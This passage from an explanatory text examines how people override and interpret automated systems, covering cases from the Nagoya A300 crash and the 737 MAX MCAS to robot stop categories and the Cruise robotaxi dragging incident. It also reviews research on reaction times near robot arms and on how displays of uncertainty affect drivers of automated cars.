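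### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the crew of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, were flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer wanted to continue the descent, so he pushed the control column forward. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot, still in go-around mode, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached, to raise the nose.

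The push neither disconnected the autopilot nor changed its mode. The stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit, but for a while its movement and the push roughly cancelled out. The aircraft kept descending, so the push appeared to be working. When the crew gave up the landing and added thrust, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The first officer had authority over the elevators, and his push affected them, but he had no authority over the stabiliser while the autopilot was engaged. After earlier incidents, Airbus had issued a modification in 1993 that let a strong push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, calls the crash the airline accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion. He quotes the US Federal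 Aviation Administration (FAA), which listed the "conflicting actions" of crew and autopilot among the contributing factors.

US certification rules for airliners now cover what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot. Rosenkrans reports that an amendment to section 25.1329, the rule on autopilots and related systems, took effect in May 2006. It was the first since 1964, and the FAA had harmonised it with European requirements. The autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage it on their own control wheel, and disengagement must set off a visual and an audible warning. A similar requirement covers the thrust levers when automation is managing the engines.

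The rule does not require every push to disconnect the autopilot. In its guidance to manufacturers, the FAA recommends that the autopilot disengage when a pilot uses enough force to show they intend to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. A manufacturer may also design an autopilot that stays engaged, if it can show that the result is safe. A slow, sustained push needs particular attention because automatic trim may move in the opposite direction and make the aircraft lurch when the autopilot disconnects.

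The guidance also covers the opposite problem, in which the autopilot switches itself off. An autopilot can hide a growing imbalance, for example by holding the wings level while ice builds up on one side. According to Rosenkrans, the FAA suggests an early alert so the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects, which specialists call "bark before bite". These requirements apply to designs certified under the amended rule, so they did not by themselves change aircraft already in service.

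### Pulling back on the 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced a different problem. An input that stopped automatic trim on earlier 737s did not stop the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software that moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, so a rule about overriding an autopilot did not cover it.

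On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the automatic trim from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column, which operated a cutout switch as well as the elevators. Boeing disabled that cutout while MCAS was active because pilots would normally be pulling back in the manoeuvres MCAS was designed for. Pulling back still raised the elevators, but it no longer stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down.

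In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's pilot manuals had not described MCAS before the first crash. A pilot who knew the older 737 well would have had good reason to expect that pulling back on the control column would stop the automatic trim, but it did not stop MCAS.

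Pilots could interrupt MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. Two cutout switches between the pilots stopped MCAS by disabling all electric trim, including the pilots' own trim switches. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before its crash used the cutout switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but at high speed the air loads made it very hard to move the stabiliser back with the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again.

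In the same aircraft, a pilot could stop MCAS for a few seconds, switch it off along with a useful control, or pull hard on the column without stopping it. The pilot had to know that overriding the automation was possible, which control would do it, and how long the effect would last.

The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and activates only once for each event. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

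### Switching off everything, or only part

A designer could remove much of this complexity by making any input switch off all the automation. Operators would then have one rule to remember, and drivers could use it across different brands of car. Kim and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which all automated driving features switch off after a takeover request. This would suit their respondents, since more than nine in ten already expected to have full control at that point.

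Full disengagement would probably have helped at Nagoya, where a disconnected autopilot would have stopped driving the stabiliser against the first officer. Its effect in Key Largo is less clear. If pressing the accelerator had also ended the automatic steering, McGee would have had to steer, and he might have left the phone where it fell, or reached for it anyway and run off the road. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot.

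But "any input" includes accidental input. Rosenkrans describes a 2007 incident in which a first officer cleaning the cockpit with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of the mode that held the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft climbed about 300 feet before the crew corrected it. Some drivers in Gothenburg also switched off Level 2 accidentally. Designers can reduce accidental overrides by requiring more force or a longer press, but a driver trying to avoid a collision needs the car to respond at once.

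Full disengagement is also harmful when the operator expects the automation to keep helping. Almost half of the survey's respondents thought a Level 3 car would keep steering after they braked, and a third would not have had their hands on the wheel. If braking switched off all the automation, some of those drivers could leave the car with nobody steering. The same design would be much safer in Level 2, because nearly all respondents expected to be holding the wheel.

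Partial override lets a driver speed up to overtake, or move over for a cyclist, without taking on the whole task and then having to switch the automation on again. But the operator has to keep track of which functions are still automated, and even professionals find this difficult. Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, although a green box highlighted each one on the main display. In December 2007, a Boeing 737 flew through another aircraft's wake, and its guidance changed from a mode that followed the selected heading to one that followed how the pilots moved the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft strayed about 70 degrees from its course.

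The better choice depends on what the operator is already doing. A light or brief input should override only the function it concerns, while a strong or sustained one should disengage the automation with a clear warning, much as the FAA recommends for autopilots. The automation should not keep working against the person in either case. Kim and colleagues surveyed people's expectations, not their driving, so the survey cannot show which arrangement would prevent more crashes. But some combinations look poor regardless, such as a Level 2 car that keeps steering after its cruise control has stopped braking. This takes away a task that helps keep the driver's eyes on the road, just when the driver most needs to watch it.

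## Kinds of stop, and how people read a machine that is not moving

An operator who does not know what an override will do can often stop the whole machine instead. But a stationary machine may have no power, or it may be about to move, with its motors on and holding it in position.

### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) applies them to robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the machine in a controlled way and cuts their power once it is still. A category 2 stop slows the machine the same way but leaves the power on.

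A stop category with a lower number is not necessarily safer. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, which can let a fast, heavy arm swing off its programmed path. A category 1 stop can avoid this. After a category 2 stop, the motors can hold up a load, but a control fault could make them move it.

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows categories 0 and 1 but not category 2. It also requires the emergency stop to work at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. Other kinds of stop may work only in some modes. On ABB's arms, the emergency stop works in both automatic and manual mode, but an input called Automatic Stop works only in automatic mode. If a factory connects the gate of a robot cell to that input, opening the gate stops the arm during production but not while a technician is programming it in manual mode, because the technician needs to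 work inside with the gate open. A colleague who has only seen the robot in production might rely on the gate to stop the arm in manual mode too.

### Seven states that look alike

The table compares seven states in which a machine stands still. Individual products differ, so it gives the usual arrangement.

| State | What triggers it | Do the motors have power? | What ends it | Can motion resume without a person? |
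|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button or pulls a cord | No, once the stop is complete | Someone resets the stop and restarts the machine | No |
| Protective stop | A scanner, light curtain, gate switch or fault check | Not after category 0 or 1; yes after category 2 | The danger clears, and on some machines someone also presses a button | On some machines |
| Monitored standstill | A person enters a space shared with the robot | Yes | The person leaves | Yes |
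| Pause | A command from an operator or a program | Yes | A command to continue | Yes, if software can send the command |
| Waiting for a signal | The program needs something from another machine | Yes | The signal arrives | Yes |
| Minimal risk condition | An automated vehicle cannot continue its trip | Often | Staff or software clear the vehicle to move | Depends on the vehicle |
| Lockout | A worker disconnects the energy supply and padlocks it off | No | The worker removes the padlock and someone restarts the machine | No |

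Monitored standstill may be the least familiar of these. A robot arm holds still with its motors on while a worker loads a part, and a safety function cuts the power if the arm starts to move. When the worker steps back, the arm can resume by itself. *Collaborative Robotics* (Jocelyn, Burlet-Vienney et al., 2019) describes this as one of four ways the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, allowed people and robots to work together. That edition called it a "safety-rated monitored stop", and the 2025 edition changed the name.

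Manufacturers change their terms too. Universal Robots now calls its protective stop a "robot stop", so a worker who learned the old term may not find it in the new manual. Workers may also have little influence over which of these states they have to deal with. Jocelyn and colleagues visited four companies in Quebec that were using or installing collaborative robots, and found that workers had taken little part in deciding what was needed or how to integrate the robots. This is a small sample from an early stage of the technology, as only one of the four installations was running.

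People cannot reliably tell which state a robot is in by watching it. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists waiting positions and unexpected start-up among the hazards of robot systems. It warns that people cannot assess the hazards of such complex processes by observation alone. For example, an arm may be waiting for a machine that is out of sight.

### A red light with two meanings

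The MiR250 is a low, flat mobile robot that carries loads of up to 250 kg around factories and warehouses. Its manufacturer, Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), describes when it stops and how to get it moving again in MiR's *Types of stop*. (ISO 10218 is mainly about robot arms, and driverless trucks like this one have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.)

Suppose a carton falls in front of the robot. Laser scanners detect it inside the protective field, an area around the robot whose size depends on the robot's speed. The robot enters a protective stop, and its lights turn red. A worker picks up the carton and steps away, which clears the field and causes the robot to drive on two seconds later, although nobody has pressed anything.

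When a technician turns the key that switches the robot between automatic and manual mode, the robot again enters a protective stop with red lights, but this time it stays there until someone presses the Restart button. Someone must also press the button after the robot starts up or detects a fault. MiR's *Safety functions overview* also requires this if the robot exceeds its speed limit or someone turns the manual brake release switch.

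A worker who has seen only the second kind of protective stop might conclude that a red robot will not move until someone presses a button. That would be wrong for the stop a passer-by is most likely to cause. The lights do not help, because MiR's *Light indicators and speaker* lists a single signal for emergency stops and protective stops. The Restart button is a better clue, since it flashes after a mode change, after startup and after someone releases the emergency stop, but it helps only people who can see it and know what the flashing means.

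The scanners don't always protect a person near the robot, either. For some tasks the robot mutes its protective fields, and a separate function then stops it if a wheel exceeds 0.3 metres per second. Someone who has often seen the robot stop for people could be wrong to expect this while the fields are muted.

MiR's descriptions of the stop button on the control panel also differ. One page describes a normal stop, which leaves the moving parts connected to power. Another describes a "manual stop", which cuts the power, applies the brakes and requires a press of Restart. The pages may refer to different versions of the robot, but an operator who relied on the wrong one would be wrong about whether the motors had power. The robot has enough states and exceptions that researchers have built a formal model of it.

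Other manufacturers use similar arrangements. According to *Operational Safety*, a chapter of the manual for an Omron mobile robot, the robot waits at least two seconds after a laser-triggered stop, then resumes without any action by the user. After an emergency stop, the user has to resolve the problem and resume operation by hand.

The colours are less consistent. Universal Robots' *Light Ring* describes an arm that shows red for an emergency stop and yellow for several other kinds of stop. Someone who learned on that arm that red means an emergency stop, which needs a manual reset, could walk up to a red MiR250 that will move again in two seconds. Customers can also reprogram the arm's light ring or switch it off, so two arms of the same model may differ.

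Additional signals can distinguish more reasons for a stop. For the MiR1200, an automated pallet truck, MiR lists separate light signals for a paused mission, a blocked path and waiting for another robot to move. These signals help only people who have learned what they mean, and visitors or lorry drivers probably have not. Few experiments seem to have tested whether bystanders can tell such states apart, so it is unclear how much the extra signals improve understanding.

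### Reset and restart

Resetting a machine clears the stop so that the machine can run again, while restarting it sets it in motion. Under ISO 13850, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. The person who releases the button may not be able to see everyone near the machine, and the separate restart gives someone a chance to check.

In practice, one press of a button can do most of both. According to an older MiR manual, the MiR250 "will immediately resume an operating state" when someone presses the flashing button after an emergency stop. That manual called it the Resume button, and the current one calls it Restart. Both names are reasonably clear, but someone who thinks the press clears an alarm could be surprised if the robot continues its mission.

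A stopped machine can also retain its last command. The Care-O-bot is a research robot that the University of Hertfordshire keeps in a house used for experiments. Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop* warns users that the robot's last destination may still be set, in which case the robot will try to go there as soon as it is active again. The instructions advise users to clear the surroundings first and, if in doubt, to restart the navigation software. The emergency stop can also activate without anyone pressing a button, for example when the wireless stop device loses its connection. The person who resets the robot may therefore not have stopped it and may not know what it was about to do.

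Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a setting called Nudge, which lets a user resume work after a protective stop by pushing on the arm instead of pressing a button. This is convenient for someone who knows about the setting and has both hands full. But a person who has been told only that the arm has stopped might push it out of the way and restart it by accident. Nudge works only if the user has enabled it and the tip of the arm is inside a defined zone, so the risk is limited to certain places and installations.

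### Why a stop button does not replace lockout

Before reaching into a machine to clear a jam or replace a part, a worker needs to be sure that nobody else can start it. An emergency stop does not ensure this, because a colleague who finds the machine stopped can release the button and restart it, possibly from a panel where they cannot see the worker inside.

In a lockout, a worker switches off the machine's energy supply at an isolating device, such as the main electrical switch or an air valve, and locks the device off with a personal padlock. Everyone else working on the machine adds their own lock. The workers then release any stored energy, for example by lowering a raised arm or venting compressed air, and try to start the machine to check that it does not start. The US workplace rule on hazardous energy expressly excludes push buttons and selector switches as isolating devices, because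 they only send a signal to the controls.

That signal can also fail. MiR warns that emergency stop buttons are not designed for frequent use and may fail to stop the robot if people press them too often. Its safety documentation estimates the probability of a dangerous failure per hour at 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop and 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ for the manual stop button, which is about 77 times higher. Even the higher rate is low, at roughly one dangerous failure in 27 years of continuous operation. But to a worker the two buttons do much the same thing, and the way the robot stops doesn't show which is more dependable.

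ABB and Doosan Robotics both describe the emergency stop as a complementary measure that companies should use in addition to guards and sensors, not instead of them. A fence protects people even if nobody notices the danger, but a stop button works only if someone notices and reaches it in time.

### How long before a robot looks broken?

People sometimes enter a robot's workspace without locking the robot out, and one reason is that it seems to have broken down. In *Human perception of robot safe speed and idle time* (1990), Mansour Rahimi and Waldemar Karwowski used real robots in an industrial setting to examine people's "safe idle time", which is how long a robot must stand idle before a person assumes it is broken and thinks its workspace is safe to enter.

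*Perception of safe robot idle time in virtual reality* (Or, Duffy and Cheung, 2009) put the same question to 32 participants in a simulated workplace and compared their answers with those from 1990. The robot's size and speed both significantly affected the idle time that participants considered safe. Participants also rated how hazardous the robot's motion seemed and how likely an error was.

Neither size nor speed determines whether a stopped robot will move again. A large arm can be waiting for a part just as a small one can, and a slow arm may have as long a wait in its program as a fast one. Size and speed do affect how badly a robot could hurt someone, so it makes sense to be more careful around large or fast ones. But waiting longer near a large robot only reduces the risk if a long pause is a sign that it has stopped for good.

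Suppose an arm normally pauses for ten seconds between parts. If it has been still for a minute, a worker who knows its rhythm has reason to think that something has changed, but can't tell what from the length of the wait alone. The arm may have failed, or the machine supplying the parts may have run out, in which case the arm will start again as soon as somebody refills it. A worker who has seen many breakdowns and few long waits will tend to assume the arm has failed even when it is waiting for parts, so experience with the robot could make this mistake more likely.

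Participants in a simulation know that the robot cannot hurt them and have no supervisor asking why the line has stopped, so the time they call safe may be longer or shorter than the time they would wait at work. A later study modelled on the 1990 work, *Impact of dynamic virtual and real robots on perceived safe waiting time*, used virtual and real robots and examined the effect of showing people a virtual accident.

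More recent work suggests that simulations capture some reactions better than others. *A Comparison of the Psychological Effects of Robot Motion* (2023) found that a moving robot made people more anxious and worse at their task in both physical and virtual settings. But in virtual reality people worked faster overall, and the robot's motion added much less to their workload. This is a reason to put more trust in Or and colleagues' finding that size and speed matter than in any particular number of seconds.

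### Pressing stop in time

Some work near robots has to be done with the power on. To teach an arm a new movement, a technician usually has to stand close to it and steer it with a teach pendant, a handheld control with its own stop button. The arm's speed is usually limited to 25 cm per second during this work. Whether that is slow enough depends on how quickly a person can notice a wrong movement and stop the arm.

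Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into perceiving the movement, deciding to press and moving the hand:

*T = Tₚ + T_d + Tₘ*

An arm at distance *d* moving towards the person at speed *v* reaches them after *d/v*, so they avoid contact only if *T* is shorter than *d/v*. At 25 cm per second, an arm 20 cm away reaches them in 0.8 seconds.

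For the hand movement they use Fitts' law, a standard formula for how long it takes to reach a target:

*Tₘ = I log₂(D/S + 0.5)*

Here *D* is the distance from the hand to the button, *S* is the size of the button, and *I* is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A hand 10 cm from a 2.5 cm button would take roughly 0.15 to 0.26 seconds to reach it. The formula assumes the person already knows where the button is.

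The decision to press stop is harder to model, because an odd movement may be harmless. Helander and colleagues treat it as a signal detection problem, in which a person sets a threshold for how suspicious a movement must look before they act. The threshold depends on how often dangerous movements occur and on the consequences of stopping for a harmless movement or failing to stop for a dangerous one. A factory where stopping the robot means a long restart and an annoyed supervisor may lead technicians to wait for stronger evidence, and so to press the button later.

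An experiment tested part of this with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, a man watched an arm move to a target and back 20 to 30 times and had to hit a large button if it went too far. It did so on three of those movements. The table gives approximate average results.

| Arm speed | Reaction time | Overrun before the arm stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | 7.5 cm |
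| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun, because people noticed a faster overrun sooner. A technician at work would probably react more slowly than these men, who knew that overruns would occur, had practised stopping them and had nothing else to do. The overruns are close to speed multiplied by reaction time, so they seem to include little braking distance, and a heavy arm would travel further.

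Helander and colleagues cite an earlier Japanese experiment in which Sugimoto and others gave people a greater surprise. Participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm, and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. The team added two standard deviations to allow for slower people, which gave 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 cm per second travels about 20 cm in that time, which is roughly the closest a technician's face would be to the robot. At 25 cm per second, it would travel 35 cm. Helander and colleagues call the 25 cm per second limit "clearly arbitrary", and these figures support that view, at least for a technician whose only protection is a stop button.

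*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (1988) recorded how far a robot arm overran and how often people failed to respond at all. An average reaction time leaves out these failures, although a person who never presses the button is in the most danger. The experiment used a General Electric P-50 arm and nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30 who did not work with robots. Helander and colleagues expected a third factor, called "human decision cost" in the paper's full title, to make people hesitate.

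*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) then tested five students and four industrial workers in conditions closer to a real workplace. The arm overran further when it moved faster, when participants had a more demanding task, when the light was very dim, and when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision. Brighter light stopped helping above 100 lux, which is dimmer than most offices. Beauchamp recommended limiting robots to 17 cm per second when people work near them without a dead-man switch.

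The design of the button matters less. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two sizes of button in ten positions on a pendant, with twelve men who each made 60 emergency stops. A one-inch button on the front was fastest, taking an average of 0.110 seconds to reach and press, and a half-inch button on the left side was slowest, at 0.169 seconds. A robot arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel about 1.5 cm in the time between them. Collins timed each stop from when the hand began to move, so his figures exclude the time taken to notice the fault and decide to act, which probably varies much more.

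All these experiments are more than 35 years old, and most used nine to twelve people, nearly all of them men. Teach pendants now normally have an enabling switch, which the technician must hold in a middle position for the arm to move. Letting go stops the arm, and so does clenching the hand in fright. This largely removes the need to reach for a button, but a technician who has not noticed the wrong movement will keep holding the switch.

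Newer studies tend to measure how people feel about robots more than how quickly they stop them. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear when the arm moved faster, but its speed had less effect on their behaviour and performance. People who feel uneasy about a robot may therefore not be much more ready to stop it.

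### When the robot falls over

Stopping a legged robot does not always make it less harmful, although the usual advice is to stop a machine if in doubt. The robot's motors hold it up, so a category 0 stop, which cuts their power, can make it collapse. An object falling freely from half a metre reaches the floor in about a third of a second, roughly as long as Helander's subjects took to press a button. A person standing beside the robot would have little chance to move away, and on a staircase the robot could fall onto someone below.

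Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has two ways to stop. One cuts the power immediately, and the other makes the robot sit down first and then cuts it, much like a category 1 stop. Sitting down first is better if someone is standing next to the robot. But if a person's hand is caught in a leg joint, the extra movement could make the injury worse, and cutting the power immediately might let them pull free.

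The choice also affects what the operator sees. When a robot folds its legs after someone presses stop, a person who expected it to freeze may think the button has failed. They may press it again, or they may try to grab the robot, putting their hands near the joints while the motors are still on.

A two-legged robot is an even harder case because it must make constant small corrections to stay upright and may have to take a step if pushed. It therefore keeps moving even at a "standstill" with the power on. ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. Until users can rely on common rules, they need to know whether each model will freeze, sit or fall when they press the stop button.

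### A car that stopped for a twentieth of a second

Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous, so designers of automated vehicles often have them pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian underneath it.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a crash involving a Cruise car and a pedestrian from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The driver of a Nissan hit the pedestrian first, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her about a quarter of a second later. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, began to move again at 1.83 seconds, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

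The software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car, after which pulling out of traffic might have been sensible. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the software also failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged the car's own position. Cameras had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car finally stopped at 8.8 seconds because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

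No light or message could have helped her or a bystander, because nobody can read and act on a signal in a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have helped if the car had waited for them. They connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move. The evidence supports him, since the staff had video of her on the bonnet, though it is less certain that they would have realised she was underneath the stationary car.

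Koopman also objects to the term "minimal risk condition". The SAE definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A police officer or firefighter told that a car has reached this condition could reasonably assume that it is safe to approach and will stay where it is, but the definition guarantees neither.

The account of the crash has some gaps. Koopman worked from the published reports, which were partly redacted. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, dealt mainly with what the company had told officials and left the safety of the cars to engineers. But Exponent, which Cruise had hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

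In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Other companies still have to decide when a car should stay put after a collision. A car that does so after every bump may block an ambulance, and San Francisco had complained before the crash that Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews and traffic. But after a collision with a person, or with something the software cannot identify, the car should wait for someone to look underneath, because a blocked lane is usually easier to put right than a second injury.

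## How systems show uncertainty and what operators make of it

The Cruise software could not warn anyone about a mistake it had not detected. But software can often detect that its sensors or predictions have become less reliable, and designers then have to decide whether and how to show this to the operator.

### Four kinds of doubt

A symbol that means "the system is uncertain" can refer to at least four things.

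| What is in doubt | Example | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has perceived | A dark patch in the lane could be a shadow or a tyre | Look at the patch |
| What will happen next | A cyclist ahead may or may not turn | Watch the cyclist and get ready to brake |
| Whether the system can cope here | Fog is scattering the laser sensor's pulses | Watch the road continuously, or take over |
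| How long until it reaches a limit | The motorway ends in about two minutes | Put the phone away and prepare to drive |

A driver can read an uncertainty symbol correctly and still not know what to do, because the symbol shows that the system is uncertain but not why, how much time is left or what the car will do by itself. For example, an amber triangle might light up on the dashboard because there is an unidentified shape in the lane, in which case the driver should look at it and perhaps brake. But the same triangle might light up because the motorway is about to end, and braking at once would then only surprise the car behind. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports a similar concern from earlier research, that abstract displays may obscure the source of the uncertainty.

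A system can most easily show how much time is left before it reaches a limit when its designers foresaw that limit. A car can count down to the end of a motorway because that point is on the map, but a sensor may fail without warning.

### A worried face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Early experiments used simple dashboard symbols. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had drivers do other tasks while a highly automated car drove. When the situation was unclear, the car displayed a schematic face with an uncertain expression. With the symbol, drivers had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, knew more about its fallibility and trusted it more.

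Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars in the instrument cluster, one for each level. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road than a control group but still took over faster. They also trusted the automation less, whereas Beller's drivers had trusted it more. These results need not conflict, because a good display should raise trust when the system is reliable and lower it when the system is not, so average trust could move either way. *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* (Heesen and Baumann, 2013) likewise reports "adjusted trust" and better mental models compared with conventional alarms.

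Kunze and colleagues tested whether trust follows the system's reliability from moment to moment. In a simulator, thirty-four drivers searched for targets on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group had an animated heartbeat on the dashboard, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

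As the fog thickened before the request, drivers with the heartbeat shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The other group's attention hardly changed. After the request, drivers with the heartbeat were, at their closest, an average of 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from having already looked at the traffic.

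Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only the drivers with the heartbeat display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. People may not connect fog with sensor trouble unless prompted, although the introduction to the display could itself have prompted this group. The heartbeat also followed the scripted fog exactly, whereas a real car would have to estimate its own reliability and could be wrong.

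### Boxes around what the car has detected

Software that misses a hazard completely cannot report uncertainty about it. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display can still help by showing drivers what the car has detected, so that they can notice what is missing.

Forty-eight drivers in a motion simulator supervised a Level 2 car through six such silent failures, by day or by night. One group had no special display, a second saw coloured boxes projected around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path as a green line, and a fourth saw both the boxes and the line. No alarm sounded during a failure, but a pedestrian might have no box around them, or the green line might run straight through them.

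Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2). The planned path had a larger effect on trust, raising it by about 16 points alone and 21 points with the boxes (the average was 46). But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds less at night.

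Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help indirectly, by improving awareness, which was associated with successful takeovers. This is plausible, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone, so having just avoided a pedestrian may have led them to rate their awareness higher. The study was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably, with only twelve drivers for each display.

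The trust results are more worrying because drivers who could see the planned path trusted the car more, even though every test event was a failure. The combined display produced the most trust but did not clearly improve awareness compared with no display. Drivers may have valued seeing what the car was about to do, which is reasonable, but a trust score cannot distinguish that from believing that the car will do the right thing.

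Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Dominates* that the type of hazard affected how drivers took over more than distraction did. Drivers took over with no other task, during a conversation or while holding items in memory. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable when a pedestrian appeared than when they came upon a crash. The study did not test a display, but its result is a reason to show what the hazard is as well as how uncertain the system is.

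### Why people learn to ignore a useful warning

A warning can be informative and still seem useless. Suppose a car drives 1,000 road segments and its automation fails in 10 of them. A warning appears in 8 of those 10, but also in 99 of the other 990.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Automation copes | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

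The chance of failure after a warning is 8/107, or about 7.5%. Without a warning it is 2/893, or about 0.2%. Failure is therefore about 33 times more likely after a warning than without one.

But a driver who ignores every warning will see no failure 99 times out of 107. If the warnings are independent of each other, about 46% of drivers will see no failure in their first ten, and they may well conclude that the symbol means nothing. Ten warnings are too few to distinguish a 7.5% failure rate from a 0.2% one.

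The right response also depends on how disruptive it is. Looking up takes a second or so and is clearly worthwhile at a risk of 7.5%. Braking hard on a motorway at every warning would probably cause more trouble than it prevented. A driver who looks up only when the warning appears will miss the two failures that come without one. This matters most in Level 2, where the driver must watch the road whatever the display shows.

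### Knowing a limit and expecting it now

Even a driver who knows the system's limits and is looking at the danger may not act. Researchers at Volvo Cars showed this in three experiments on a Swedish test track, published in 2018. The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle and steered itself almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then swerved, leaving a bag of rubbish or a stationary inflatable car about three seconds ahead.

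In the first experiment, the car braked by itself. In the other two, it did not, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The researchers report that these drivers were looking at the obstacle when they crashed, although about six of the sixteen who crashed in the last experiment had glanced away during the final five seconds.

These drivers had received plenty of instruction. Drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise. Drivers in the third attended a 30-minute class, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and included a video of a driver who had to avoid one. The car also reminded drivers to watch the road, and half of those in the third experiment had to keep their hands on the wheel. This requirement did not help, as nine of those 30 drivers crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it.

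A driver can know that the car may miss objects without expecting it to miss the bag ahead in the next two seconds. The Volvo drivers had learned about the car's limits in a class up to two weeks earlier, but half an hour of faultless driving by the car had given them evidence that it would not miss the bag. One driver recalled thinking "no it might handle this". Sarter and Woods called the airline pilots' unused knowledge inert, and the Volvo drivers' knowledge seems similar.

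Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their inaction to themselves. Some drivers suspected that hitting a target on a test track would not be dangerous, so 28% is a poor estimate of the crash rate on real roads. Most drivers avoided the obstacle, but the experiments are strong evidence that watching the road does not guarantee a response and that general instruction about the car's limits does not fully solve the problem. A signal that the car had not detected the bag might have worked better, though Wang's results suggest that even such a signal may not be enough.

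### The wrong answer to a stopped car

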